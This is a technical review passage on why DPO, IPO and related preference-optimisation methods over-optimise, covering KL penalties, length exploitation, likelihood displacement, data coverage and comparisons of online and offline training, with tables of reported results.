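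In *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) tuned the penalty separately for each loss and settled on β = 0.05 for DPO and τ = 0.01 for IPO. By the rule for close preferences, DPO at 0.05 moves a policy about as far as IPO at 0.0125, so their tuned settings allowed roughly the same movement. When they weakened the penalty further on a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, response quality fell at high KL divergence with both losses, so IPO also over-optimises if the penalty is weak enough.

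### How similar the curves are to PPO's

Rafailov and colleagues fitted their win rates with the formula Gao and colleagues used for reinforcement learning, R = d(α − β log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence. The formula's error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence.

The formula's good fit doesn't show that DPO and PPO over-optimise for the same reason, because several formulas can describe a rise followed by a fall. A quadratic in d had about the same error, and Gao and colleagues found that form for best-of-n sampling, which doesn't train a policy. The formula also decreases without limit as d grows, while a win rate can't go below zero, so it can only be accurate over a limited range.

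The fit doesn't show which method loses more quality either. Gao and colleagues trained PPO on different models and measured quality with a gold reward model instead of GPT-4's preferences. A direct test would have to train PPO and DPO from the same starting model on the same comparisons, and evaluate both with the same judge. Ideally it would repeat the evaluation with more than one judge, since changing GPT-4's prompt reversed the ranking of DPO and PPO in the original DPO experiments.

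### Accuracy on held-out comparisons

One candidate signal for when to stop training is the accuracy of the implicit reward, the share of held-out pairs on which the preferred response gets the higher implicit reward. Researchers commonly evaluate separate reward models by the same measure.

For DPO and SLiC, Rafailov and colleagues found little or no correlation between this accuracy and win rate. IPO showed a weak positive correlation, but only because larger models did better on both measures. Among IPO models of the same size, accuracy didn't predict win rate. The training loss didn't predict win rate any better.

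This makes sense because accuracy depends on how the policy ranks two existing summaries, while win rate depends on the summaries it writes itself. As the policy moves away from the reference policy, its summaries become less like those in the dataset. A developer therefore has to have fresh samples judged at several checkpoints, which removes some of the convenience of training without a reward model.

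### Length

Length is the best-known feature that DPO exploits. Park and colleagues (2024) found that responses kept getting longer throughout DPO training, even after the win rate stopped improving. They proposed adding a length correction to the objective.

Rafailov and colleagues tested the length correction on their 2.8-billion-parameter model. It improved length-adjusted win rates, but the model still over-optimised, possibly more than before, and did worse than ordinary DPO over part of the KL range. Length therefore can't be the only thing DPO exploits.

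They also measured how well length alone predicts the implicit reward. For held-out posts, they sampled summaries from each trained model and fitted the log-ratio log(π/π_ref) as a multiple of the summary's length. Length explained much more of the variation in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the larger two, and more in models with small KL budgets. They hypothesise that a model with limited capacity or a small KL budget relies on the simplest features that predict preferences.

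The log-ratio is a sum over tokens, and on a policy's own samples each token adds a positive amount on average. Longer summaries will therefore tend to have higher log-ratios even if the policy has no preference for length. As a result, the correlation overstates how much the models reward length for its own sake, though this effect doesn't obviously explain the difference between model sizes.

A later result gives another reason for caution about length corrections, because the correction improved DPO's results when a reward model judged them but worsened them when GPT-4 did. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on the Anthropic dialogues and compared its responses with the preferred responses in the dataset. The reward model favoured the length-corrected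 model's responses 84% of the time, against 82% for ordinary DPO. GPT-4 favoured them 58% of the time, against 71% for ordinary DPO.

Lamparth and colleagues explain how correcting for length can create another problem. In their GRPO experiment, a length penalty made the model overconfident and lowered its accuracy on TriviaQA from 0.56 to 0.41. Hedging takes words, so the penalty discourages it.

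They list Park and colleagues' correction among five published methods for which true quality fell in at least one setting. But they did not repeat their own experiment with DPO, and none of the 30 works in their survey measured how confident the trained model's responses were. It is still unknown whether DPO's length correction produces overconfidence or some other side effect that lowers GPT-4's evaluation of the responses.

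### A penalty computed on old responses

Nguyen and colleagues attribute DPO's over-optimisation to the way its loss limits movement. While the policy is still close to the reference policy, the DPO loss for a pair is approximately

0.69 − βh/2 + β²h²/8

The second term favours a larger gap h, and the third, which is DPO's substitute for a KL penalty, limits it. If the responses come from the current policy, lowering the average of h² moves the weights in the same direction as lowering the KL divergence. In offline training the responses come from the reference policy or some other source, so the two directions agree only near the start. As the policy moves away, the third term still limits the gaps between the training responses, but it has less influence on the responses the policy now gives.

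Nguyen and colleagues illustrate this with four possible responses and known rewards. At high β, the squared term and the KL penalty pull the policy in nearly the same direction, but at low β the directions diverge and can even be opposite.

IPO has the same weakness. Its loss is exactly quadratic in h, but training still computes it on a fixed set of responses. This suggests that IPO's advantage over DPO should shrink once the policy has moved far from the data.

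The proposed remedy, importance-sampled DPO, weights each pair by how likely the current policy is to produce it, relative to the reference policy. The weight is the probability ratio π/π_ref of the preferred response multiplied by that of the rejected one. If the preferred response is half as likely as under the reference policy and the rejected one a tenth as likely, the pair's weight is 0.05. A cap on the weights prevents a few pairs from dominating an update.

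To test this, Nguyen and colleagues trained a Llama model on Reddit summaries for two passes. They used a gold reward model to label the preferences and evaluate the results. At β = 0.01, ordinary DPO, DPO with the length correction and DPO with an added supervised loss on the preferred responses all over-optimised. Their win rates peaked after 30–40% of the data and then fell. Among the earlier corrections, only χPO, which uses a stronger penalty than KL alone, avoided this decline. Importance-sampled DPO kept improving or stayed level, at a much lower KL divergence.

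Part of this success comes from stopping early. Both responses in a pair tend to become less likely during DPO training, so their importance weights shrink and the updates get smaller. At β = 0.01 the policy settled at a KL divergence of about 30. Stopping this way has the advantage of not needing an evaluation set, but a developer with a reliable judge might get a similar result by choosing the best DPO checkpoint. Early stopping doesn't explain everything, since at β = 0.1 importance-sampled DPO moved further from the reference policy than the other methods and achieved a higher win rate.

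The experiment changes only the weights, keeping the comparisons and the logistic loss the same. If this prevents a decline, the logistic loss can't be the whole cause.

### Moving the reference policy

Gorbatovski and colleagues take almost the opposite approach and let the policy move further from its starting point. They update the reference policy during training, either by replacing it with the current policy at fixed intervals or by shifting its weights part of the way towards the current policy's at every step.

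DPO's loss flattens as the gap on a pair grows. They suggest that this makes it difficult to reverse a phase of training in which both responses are losing probability. Updating the reference policy returns the gap to zero, where the loss is more sharply curved. This argument suits DPO better than IPO, whose loss doesn't flatten. For IPO, the main effect is probably that each time the policy is copied into the reference, it gets a new target measured from there. Over several copies, the total gap can grow to several times the limit that was IPO's main attraction.

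GPT-4 compared the outputs of the updated versions with those of ordinary DPO and IPO on 500 Reddit posts. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each updated version won and lost; the rest were ties.

| | 2.8 billion parameters | 6.9 billion | 12 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, copied every 512 steps | 47–42 | 49–41 | 42–46 |
| DPO, shifted 60% every step | 46–42 | 40–48 | 44–45 |
| IPO, copied every 512 steps | 46–45 | 53–38 | 47–38 |
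| IPO, shifted 60% every step | 43–45 | 39–48 | 39–48 |

With 500 posts, differences of less than about eight points could easily be due to chance. Occasional copying clearly helped IPO at the two larger sizes and probably helped DPO at 6.9 billion parameters. Updating at every step made IPO worse at both larger sizes.

The evidence on over-optimisation comes from the 2.8-billion-parameter model, trained on the Anthropic dialogues at several penalty strengths. GPT-4 scored its responses to 150 provocative prompts for qualities such as coherence and helpfulness. At low KL divergence, the ordinary and updated versions scored about the same. At higher divergence, the ordinary versions' scores declined first, and the updated versions reached a higher peak. The differences were small, with all the averages within about one point of each other on a ten-point scale.

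*KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2025) reports less favourable results for moving references. Lee and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on the same dialogues and used PairRM, a small model that ranks responses, as the judge. Both ways of updating the reference policy led to a higher KL divergence than ordinary DPO, and neither performed as well as Lee and colleagues' own method at the same divergence.

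Both papers find that a moving reference lets the policy move further, but they differ on whether the extra distance is worth it. They used different models, prompts and judges, so it's hard to say which result is more typical. If Gorbatovski and colleagues are right that quality can keep rising at distances where it falls under ordinary DPO, then KL divergence alone can't cause the harm, and the direction of the movement must matter too.

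### A separate penalty for each pair

Lee and colleagues' method, ε-DPO, keeps the reference policy fixed and adjusts the penalty strength β for each pair. At each step it estimates how the policy would score the pair if the penalty were slightly weaker or stronger. It does this without extra training, by enlarging the differences between the policy's and the reference's token scores to imitate a weaker penalty and shrinking them to imitate a stronger one.

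If the log-odds of the preferred response rise steadily as the penalty weakens, the pair gets a smaller β for that step. If they rise steadily as the penalty strengthens, it gets a larger β. Otherwise β stays the same. The average β over the batch becomes the starting value for the next step.

The following scores are for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had already been instruction-tuned. Rows labelled "moving reference" use Gorbatovski and colleagues' method with a shift of 80% at every step.

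| | AlpacaEval 2, length-adjusted win rate | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.3% | 32.6% |
| IPO | 35.6% | 30.5% |
| DPO, moving reference | 43.5% | 34.7% |
| IPO, moving reference | 43.6% | 33.8% |
| ε-DPO | 46.4% | 36.7% |

Both papers took the DPO and IPO scores from an earlier publication instead of rerunning the methods, so small differences in set-up may account for part of the gains.

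DPO leads IPO by almost five points on AlpacaEval 2 with a fixed reference policy, but the two are level with a moving one. This is to be expected, because a reference policy that moves 80% of the way to the current policy at every step stays close to it, which keeps h close to zero for every pair. At h = 0, each loss has the same slope for every pair, and the slopes of the two losses differ only by a constant factor, which acts much like a change in learning rate. The difference between DPO and IPO in ordinary training must therefore come from what happens when h becomes large.

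It's less clear why ε-DPO works. In DPO, raising β for a pair of responses strengthens the penalty but also makes the updates from that pair larger. Lee and colleagues found that ε-DPO tends to raise β on pairs the policy barely separates, so those pairs produce larger updates. An earlier method, β-DPO, instead raises β when the gap between the responses is already large. β-DPO scored 43.4% on AlpacaEval 2, also above ordinary DPO. Since opposite adjustments both help, the gains may come more from tuning, or from a change in the average penalty, than from the reasons given for either method.

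These benchmarks also give only one score per trained model, so a higher score could mean that the method delays over-optimisation or that it improves the policy at every distance from the reference. Lee and colleagues' Gemma experiment is more useful here because it varied β from 0.01 to 0.5. ε-DPO's best result was better than DPO's best, so the improvement didn't come only from DPO using the wrong fixed β.

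## Responses that no comparison covers

A preference dataset usually contains only two of the vast number of responses the policy could write to a prompt. The DPO and IPO losses depend only on h, the change in the log-odds between those two responses, so neither specifies how much probability the policy should give to any other response. Rafailov and colleagues attribute the falling win rates in their 2024 experiments to this lack of constraint.

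### Many policies with the same loss

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, which the reference policy makes equally likely. Labellers have compared A with B twice, and each has won once. Nobody has compared C with anything. DPO's loss is lowest when h is zero, which means that A and B stay equally likely. All of these policies achieve that:

| | A | B | C | DPO loss per comparison | KL from reference |
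|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Never C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.41 |
| Mostly C | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.693 | 0.70 |
| Almost always C | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.999 | 0.693 | 1.09 |

Rafailov and colleagues list (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0, 0, 1) among the infinitely many solutions. The loss is undefined at (0, 0, 1) because it contains the logarithm of 0/0, but a policy can get arbitrarily close to that point without changing the loss. IPO's loss is also lowest at h = 0 in this example, so the same policies minimise it.

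The log-ratios log(π/π_ref) of all responses to a prompt form a vector, and each comparison subtracts one entry from another. Adding the same number to the entries of all the compared responses leaves every difference unchanged, so the loss stays the same. This multiplies the probabilities of those responses by a common factor, and the probabilities of the other responses change to keep the total at one. Such changes belong to the null space of the comparison data. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) proves that any policy that minimises the DPO loss still minimises it if you shrink the probabilities of the compared responses together and distribute the remainder over the others in any way.

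DPO's loss leaves the probabilities of responses that no comparison covers free even when no labels conflict, although Rafailov and colleagues suggest that the argument for this needs something like conflicting labels. Conflicting labels only give the loss a finite minimum.

The loss allows the policy to move to C but doesn't favour it, so the outcome depends on the network. If the policy had a separate adjustable score for every response, training on one comparison would always make the preferred response more likely, because gradient descent would raise its score, lower the rejected response's score by the same amount and leave all other scores unchanged. But a language model uses the same weights for all its responses, so an update on one pair also affects other responses.

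Kim and colleagues found that one gradient step on a single comparison made the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely, and hardly affected unrelated responses. It also noticeably raised the probability of a response similar in meaning to the preferred one. After one step on a whole dataset, many preferred responses had become less likely.

Rafailov and colleagues tracked where the probability goes in a problem small enough to list every possible response. A small recurrent network chose one of three actions three times in a row, giving 27 possible sequences. They trained the network to imitate three of these, then applied DPO, IPO or SLiC to one comparison between two of the three. With each loss, the compared sequences could lose much of their probability to a few sequences outside the comparison. The pattern was similar at β = 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5.

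The runs were noisy, and in one DPO run the preferred sequence kept a substantial share of the probability. As the argument implies, IPO's finite target offered no evident protection. Rafailov and colleagues deliberately made the data sparse and did not run PPO on the same problem. The experiment therefore shows that direct methods can drift in this way, but not that PPO would avoid this drift.

### A theorem about PPO's solutions and DPO's

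Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) claim in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* that PPO has fewer solutions of this kind. DPO's solutions are the policies that minimise its loss, and PPO's are the best policies for a reward model that fits the same comparisons as well as possible. According to their theorem, PPO's solutions are a proper subset of DPO's.

The proof that DPO can reach all of PPO's solutions is sound, because the best policy for a reward model fits the comparisons as well as the reward model does.

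To show that DPO has additional solutions, Xu and colleagues use a counterexample in which the only label prefers A to B:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A solution for DPO | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| The solution for PPO | 1 | 0 | 0 |

DPO's loss is at its lowest because the policy never produces B. PPO can't reach this policy because C starts with zero probability, and no reward can raise it.

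The counterexample depends on that zero probability. A language model normally gives every possible token a positive probability, so every response has a positive probability too. The implicit reward of any policy that minimises DPO's loss can then serve as a reward model. It fits the comparisons as well as any reward model can, and the best policy for it is that same DPO policy. PPO can therefore reach every solution that DPO can.

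Suppose the reference policy gives C a probability of 0.02 instead of zero, and β = 1:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 |
| Policy trained with DPO | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.899 |
| Its implicit reward | −1.6 | −6.2 | 3.8 |

A reward model with the scores in the last row has a loss of only 0.01 on the comparison between A and B. If PPO found the best policy for this reward model, that policy would also produce C 90% of the time. When every label on a pair agrees, as here, no policy that gives every response a nonzero probability can reach the minimum loss. The two sets of solutions then coincide in the limit, as B's probability and the loss both approach zero.

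The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect DPO to over-optimise more when the policy is a real language model. PPO and DPO still differ in how they treat C during training.

### Paying for an uncovered response

If a response C that no comparison covers becomes likely under PPO, it appears in the training batches, and the KL penalty subtracts β log(π(C)/π_ref(C)) from its score. The updates then make C less likely again unless its score is high enough to outweigh the penalty. In offline DPO, C can reach a probability of 0.9 without ever appearing in training.

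PPO still fails if the reward model overrates C by enough. In the example above, C must outscore A by about 5.4β for the best policy to produce C 90% of the time and A 10%. That is 5.4 points at β = 1, but only 0.27 points at β = 0.05, a typical setting for summarisation. DPO can shift probability to C without any such error, because nothing in its loss prevents it.

Xu and colleagues tested this on an artificial problem with eight prompts and eight responses, where the dataset compared only some of the responses to each prompt. DPO raised the probability of one uncovered response from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated some uncovered responses, but PPO kept their probabilities low, which they attribute to the KL penalty. This small test is better evidence of a practical difference than the theorem is, because DPO raised the probability of a response that the reference policy could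 already produce.

Pipano and colleagues prove that DPO's loss can be derived from an objective that penalises movement only on the responses in the dataset. The usual derivation penalises movement on every possible response, but leads to the same loss. Under the narrower objective, raising the probability of an uncovered response incurs no penalty. If some uncovered response has at least as high a reward as the compared ones, the best policy gives each compared response at most 37% of its reference probability.

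### When the preferred response loses probability

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) coined the term "likelihood displacement" in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They call it benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the preferred ones, and catastrophic if those responses are much worse.

They reduced the problem to one prompt and one-token answers. The prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. After supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers, they trained each model with DPO on a single prompt. They repeated this for ten randomly chosen prompts and averaged the largest fall in the preferred answer's probability:

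| Model | Preferred | Rejected | Probability of preferred answer | Notable gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, 1 billion parameters | Yes | No | 0.96 to 0.27 | Other forms of "yes" |
| OLMo, 1 billion | No | Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | "Yes", and another form of "no" |
| Gemma, 2 billion | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.77 | Other forms of "yes" |
| Gemma, 2 billion | No | Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | "Yes", "Yeah", and other forms of "no" |
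| Llama 3, 8 billion | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Other forms of "yes" |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | Sure | Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | "No", "Never", "Maybe", and other forms of "sure" |

The largest fall, to 0.03, was harmless because the model mostly gave the same answer with different capitals or spacing. The harmful cases occurred when the preferred and rejected answers had similar meanings.

The effect appeared with one example and one token per answer, and also in models that had skipped supervised fine-tuning. It can occur without any of the causes proposed earlier, which were limited model capacity, competition between many examples or tokens, and the supervised stage before DPO. Razin and colleagues also found it with IPO.

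### Similar responses

Razin and colleagues trace displacement to the way a language model represents text. The model computes each token's score as the inner product of a vector for the token and a vector for the context. Suppose, for simplicity, that each vector is a single number, with "Yes" at +1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −2. To raise the score of "No" relative to "Never", training has to increase the context vector. For each unit of increase, the score of "Never" falls by two, that of "No" falls by one and that of "Yes" rises by one.

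| | No | Never | Yes | Ratio of No to Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 8.5 |
| After moving two units | 0.24 | 0.004 | 0.76 | 63 |

The model has learned the recorded preference, but it now usually answers "Yes". In real models, vectors have thousands of dimensions and training also changes the token vectors, so the effect is usually less clear-cut. It is strongest when the preferred and rejected tokens have similar vectors, because the difference between them can then point towards some other token.

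For longer responses, Razin and colleagues calculate a similarity score for each pair. They sum the model's context vectors over the tokens of each response, take the inner product of the two sums, and subtract the squared norm of the preferred response's sum. In UltraFeedback and another dataset, they could identify the pairs that contributed most to displacement with this score but not with other similarity measures.

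They also showed that displacement can undo safety training. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model to prefer refusing unsafe requests, and its refusal rate on a safety benchmark fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Training had moved probability from the preferred refusals to answers that complied with the requests.

Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, work out when one DPO step lowers the preferred response's probability. If g_w and g_l are the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities, the change has the same sign as

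‖g_w‖² − g_w · g_l

A training step makes the preferred response less likely only when its gradient, g_w, points in a similar direction to the rejected response's gradient, g_l, and g_l is longer. Responses tend to have larger gradients as they become less likely, which may explain why this drop can start late in training. In a run with a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the preferred response's probability rose slowly at first and then fell, while the rejected response's probability fell throughout.

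Jian and colleagues also claim that the lost probability mainly goes to whichever response was already most likely. To test this, they sampled answers to "11 × 12" and trained on five correct and five incorrect ones, leaving out the model's most likely answer. DPO made the correct answers more likely and the incorrect ones less likely, but it also raised the probability of the omitted answer, which no comparison covered. The claim can't be a general rule, though, because in Razin and colleagues' experiments the preferred answer usually started as the most likely one and still lost probability.

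The probability of an exact response is also a poor measure of how much probability training has moved to other responses. In *Rethinking DPO*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) found that the combined probability of the preferred and rejected responses fell steadily during DPO training of a small Qwen model. But a 100-token response with an average token probability of 0.5 has a total probability of about 10⁻³⁰, so even if that fell to zero, almost no probability would move to other responses. The fall matters only if the model also becomes less likely to write similar responses. Cho and colleagues think it does, but the combined probability doesn't measure this.

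### Improvement with falling likelihood

Likelihood displacement is not always a sign of failure. Rafailov and colleagues point out that supervised fine-tuning usually trains the reference policy on the preferred responses, so these roughly resemble its own samples. Averaged over such samples, log(π/π_ref) starts at zero and cannot rise above it as the policy changes, because the average equals −KL(π_ref ‖ π). The penalty uses the opposite direction, KL(π ‖ π_ref).

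Even the best policy lowers the average log-ratio over the reference policy's samples. In the first three-response example, the best policy at β = 1 earned a higher reward than the reference policy, but its average log-ratio was −0.25.

Rafailov and colleagues found that win rates rose as likelihood began to fall, then declined as it fell further, the same pattern as with KL divergence, the usual measure. Their argument depends on the preferred responses resembling the reference policy's output, so it doesn't explain the displacement that Razin and colleagues saw without supervised fine-tuning.

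In *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) tested whether keeping preferred responses likely improves the model. They trained Cohere models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, using DPO, IPO and a hinge loss at six settings each. They then used a reward model to compare the outputs with those of other chat models on 433 prompts.

Neither a higher likelihood for the preferred responses nor a wider likelihood gap between preferred and rejected responses reliably produced better outputs. A curve fitted the relationship between likelihood and win probability about 25% more closely than a straight line. In the 7-billion-parameter model, very wide gaps with DPO and IPO coincided with falling win probabilities after about 1,000 steps, roughly halfway through the single pass over the data.

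Models that assigned a higher likelihood to the preferred responses recalled facts better, while those that assigned a slightly lower likelihood produced more varied outputs and did better on new prompts. These findings rely on scores from a reward model, so people might rate the policies higher or lower than the scores suggest.

Shi, Land and colleagues propose two warning signs that a developer can check without a judge. The first is a fall in the entropy of the model's ten most likely next tokens, where entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread. Entropy should rise at first as the preferred tokens become less dominant. If it then falls, other tokens may have become more likely than the preferred ones. The second sign is a fall in the combined probability of the ten most likely tokens, which means that unlikely tokens are becoming more probable and the output more random. Both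 signs are better indicators of where the probability has gone than the likelihood of the preferred response is.

### How much coverage a method needs

Theorists measure coverage by comparing how likely the trained policy and the source of the data are to produce each response. If the policy is at most C times as likely as the data source to produce any response, the average error on the policy's responses is at most C times the average error on the data. For example, if the average error on the data is 0.01 and C is 100, the average error on the policy's responses could be as large as 1. If the policy can produce a response that the data source can't, C is infinite and the bound no longer limits the error.

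Song and colleagues used this idea in *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) to compare offline and online training. As Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, the result depends on whether training can limit the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy. If it can, the data only need to cover policies within that limit. Accurate reward differences on the reference policy's responses then ensure a nearly optimal policy, though the possible shortfall grows with C. Without the limit, the data have to cover every policy that training could reach. Measuring this KL divergence requires samples from the current policy, which offline DPO and IPO don't use.

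Chen, Chen and colleagues note that the KL limit doesn't guarantee good coverage on its own. Suppose a response has a probability of one in a million under the reference policy and 1% under the trained policy. The increase adds only about 0.08 to the KL divergence, but the response is now 10,000 times as likely. A reward model could be very wrong about this response with hardly any effect on its average accuracy.

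χPO, a variant of DPO by Huang and colleagues, uses a penalty that reacts more strongly to such increases. It adds the chi-squared divergence to the KL divergence. Chi-squared divergence is the reference policy's average of (t − 1)², where t is the ratio π/π_ref. In the one-in-a-million example it is about 100.

In the loss, this change replaces log t with t + log t for each response:

| t | DPO: log t | χPO: t + log t |
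|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.3 | 12.3 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | −2.3 | −2.2 |

In χPO, a tenfold increase in the preferred response's probability counts for much more than in DPO, so the policy needs a smaller increase to fit the same comparison. This limits large increases on the compared responses. But the two losses are almost the same when both responses become unlikely, so χPO still allows both to lose probability. It also computes its loss only on the dataset, so it does not penalise the policy when an uncovered response becomes more likely.

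### Corrections as tests

If DPO's main problem is that training never evaluates responses outside the comparisons, then changing the loss on the compared responses should reduce the damage but not reliably prevent it. Evidence from the corrections tried so far is mixed.

Pipano and colleagues looked for penalties that make displacement less likely. An f-divergence measures distance by averaging a function f(t) over the reference policy's responses. For KL, f(t) = t log t, which is lowest at t = 0.37, the source of the 37% figure above. The chi-squared and KL mixture in χPO is lowest at 0.57. Pipano and colleagues call a penalty displacement-resistant if its lowest point is at t = 1 or higher. They prove that this condition is necessary to rule out the narrower objective's pull towards displacement, but not that it is sufficient.

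They chose f(t) = (log t)²/2, which satisfies the condition but isn't convex, and named the resulting method SquaredPO. It replaces log t in DPO's loss with (log t)/t. In their experiment on Reddit summaries, GPT-4 compared each method's output with that of the original Llama chat model:

| Passes over the data | SquaredPO win rate | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8% | 51.2% | 51.8% |
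| 2 | 50.6% | 48.9% | 45.0% |
| 4 | 51.0% | 48.3% | 34.7% |

DPO's decline coincided with persistent displacement of preferred responses. Of the preferred responses that became less likely in the first pass, 99.6% became even less likely in each of the next three passes. With SquaredPO, only 4.2% did, and the average drop in likelihood was much smaller.

SquaredPO prevented the decline but hardly improved on the starting model. All the runs used β = 0.01, at which DPO needs h = 200 to reach a two-point gap in implicit reward. SquaredPO reaches the same gap if the rejected response falls to 2% of its reference probability and the preferred response's probability doesn't change, which corresponds to h of about 4. SquaredPO may therefore have prevented the decline mostly by moving the policy less. Pipano and colleagues did not tune β for SquaredPO, so a weaker penalty might have produced more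 improvement, or the same decline as DPO.

Another common correction adds a supervised loss, −α log π(y_w|x), which directly rewards a high probability for the preferred response. This removes some of the freedom in DPO's loss, because making the preferred response more likely takes probability from the others. Cho and colleagues show that the balance between the two losses is difficult to set. At the common values β = 0.1 and α = 1, the supervised loss initially pushes the preferred response up 20 times as strongly as DPO does, and this ratio grows as DPO's weight on the pair shrinks.

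DPO-Positive instead adds a penalty that applies only when the preferred response becomes less likely than under the reference policy. Cho and colleagues compared this penalty with the added supervised loss on an artificial task with four prompts and four responses per prompt, two of which never appeared in the comparisons. DPO-Positive stopped the preferred responses from becoming less likely, but some unseen responses still gained probability, as they did with ordinary DPO, because probability taken from the rejected response doesn't have to go to the preferred one. The supervised loss prevented these gains. But when Cho and colleagues trained the small Qwen model for 100 passes over 1% of UltraFeedback, the supervised loss moved the policy far from the reference, while DPO-Positive kept it close.

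Bounded DPO replaces the rejected response's probability in the loss with a mixture of the policy's and the reference policy's. This limits how far training can reduce the loss by making the rejected response less likely. With an equal mixture and one preference pair, the preferred response keeps at least half of its original probability as long as the loss falls at every step. But the loss is lowest when the policy always gives the preferred response, so Bounded DPO avoids displacement but fits a single label with complete certainty, which IPO's designers wanted to prevent.

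The benchmark scores are for instruction following (IFEval) and school mathematics (GSM8K):

| | IFEval, 0.5 billion parameters | IFEval, 7 billion | GSM8K, 0.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.3 | 72.7 | 27.5 |
| DPO with supervised loss | 26.0 | 73.5 | 26.9 |
| DPO-Positive | 26.5 | 72.5 | 29.0 |
| Bounded DPO | 27.2 | 74.3 | 30.0 |

Cho and colleagues ran each configuration once, and IFEval has only 541 prompts, so most of these differences could be due to chance. The scores also come from finished models, so we can't tell from them whether any correction prevents a decline with further training. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiment on Reddit summaries, DPO with a supervised loss still peaked and then declined.

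Evidence from data filtering suggests that poor coverage is not the whole explanation. Razin and colleagues removed the pairs with the highest similarity scores and found that this prevented the drop in refusals more effectively than adding a supervised loss. Filtering leaves more responses uncovered, so it should have made the problem worse if coverage alone mattered. Poor coverage allows probability to move to unseen responses, but similar pairs seem to cause much of that movement.

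HyPO, Song and colleagues' method, tests the effect of the missing penalty more directly. It keeps DPO's fixed comparisons and adds a KL penalty computed on new, unlabelled responses from the current policy. If C became likely in the three-response example, it would appear in these samples and the penalty would push its probability back down. This would happen even if C were the best of the three responses, because the KL penalty doesn't depend on quality.

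## Fresh samples, explicit reward models and the loss function

HyPO samples from the current policy, but only to calculate its KL penalty. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) point out in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that adding this penalty to DPO doesn't completely close the gap with fully online methods. PPO also uses a reward model to score its fresh responses, and its loss is different from HyPO's. To find out which difference matters, researchers have run experiments that change fewer things at once.

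### The same loss on fixed and fresh responses

In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) used the IPO loss throughout and varied the source of the responses. They trained an 11-billion-parameter T5 model to predict preferences, treated it as the gold standard, and used it to relabel four public datasets: Reddit summaries, Anthropic's separate helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues, and conversations from Chat Arena, a site where users compare chatbots.

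Offline IPO trained a 770-million-parameter policy directly on the gold labels. Online IPO first used those labels to train a proxy preference model of the same size. The current policy then generated pairs of responses, and the proxy model labelled the preferred response in each pair. Both versions therefore depended on the same original comparisons.

The gold model scored the policies against a strong baseline on 2,048 prompts. For both online and offline IPO, the win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. Online IPO generally did better at the same divergence, and its peak was higher on all four datasets. The difference was larger for summaries and helpfulness than for the other two. Tuning can't explain the difference, because the offline results came from a range of learning rates, penalty strengths and run lengths, while the online runs used one setting.

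Fresh responses therefore improved the policy but did not prevent over-optimisation. The proxy became less accurate as the online policy moved away from the proxy's training data, and Tang and colleagues think this partly explains the decline. Gao and colleagues gave the same explanation for PPO.

### What fresh responses contribute

The online runs had a proxy preference model and fresh responses, and the offline runs had neither. To test whether the responses and their labels were enough on their own, Tang and colleagues saved every pair from an online run, with the proxy's labels, and trained a new policy on them offline. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduces the online run, because the same starting model receives the same sequence of updates. Shuffling the pairs keeps the same responses and labels, but the responses no longer come from the current policy.

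Training on the shuffled data was hardly better than ordinary offline training, except on Chat Arena, where it came close to the online result. So with IPO, neither a wider range of responses nor labels from a separate model explains most of the gap between online and offline training. A little shuffling did no harm, which suggests that responses only need to come from a policy close to the current one.

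They also tested four other explanations:

| Possible reason for the gap | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The offline responses are poor | Take both responses from the finished online policy | Win rate only slightly above the starting model's |
| Offline policies are poor classifiers | Compare accuracy on the dataset's pairs with win rate | Little correlation |
| Losses that contrast two responses work badly offline | Use supervised training on each pair's winner | Gap remained, except on Chat Arena |
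| The policy is too small | Train policies with 3 and 11 billion parameters | Gap shrank slowly |

The first result is the most surprising, because the trained policy was much worse than the policy that generated its data. Tang and colleagues see this as a failure of IPO's theory, which they interpret as guaranteeing an improvement over the policy that generated the data. They suspect that the theory fails because it assumes this policy can produce every response. But the theory doesn't guarantee that improvement, because the KL penalty favours policies close to the reference policy, here the weak starting model. The optimal policy can therefore be worse than the one that generated the data.

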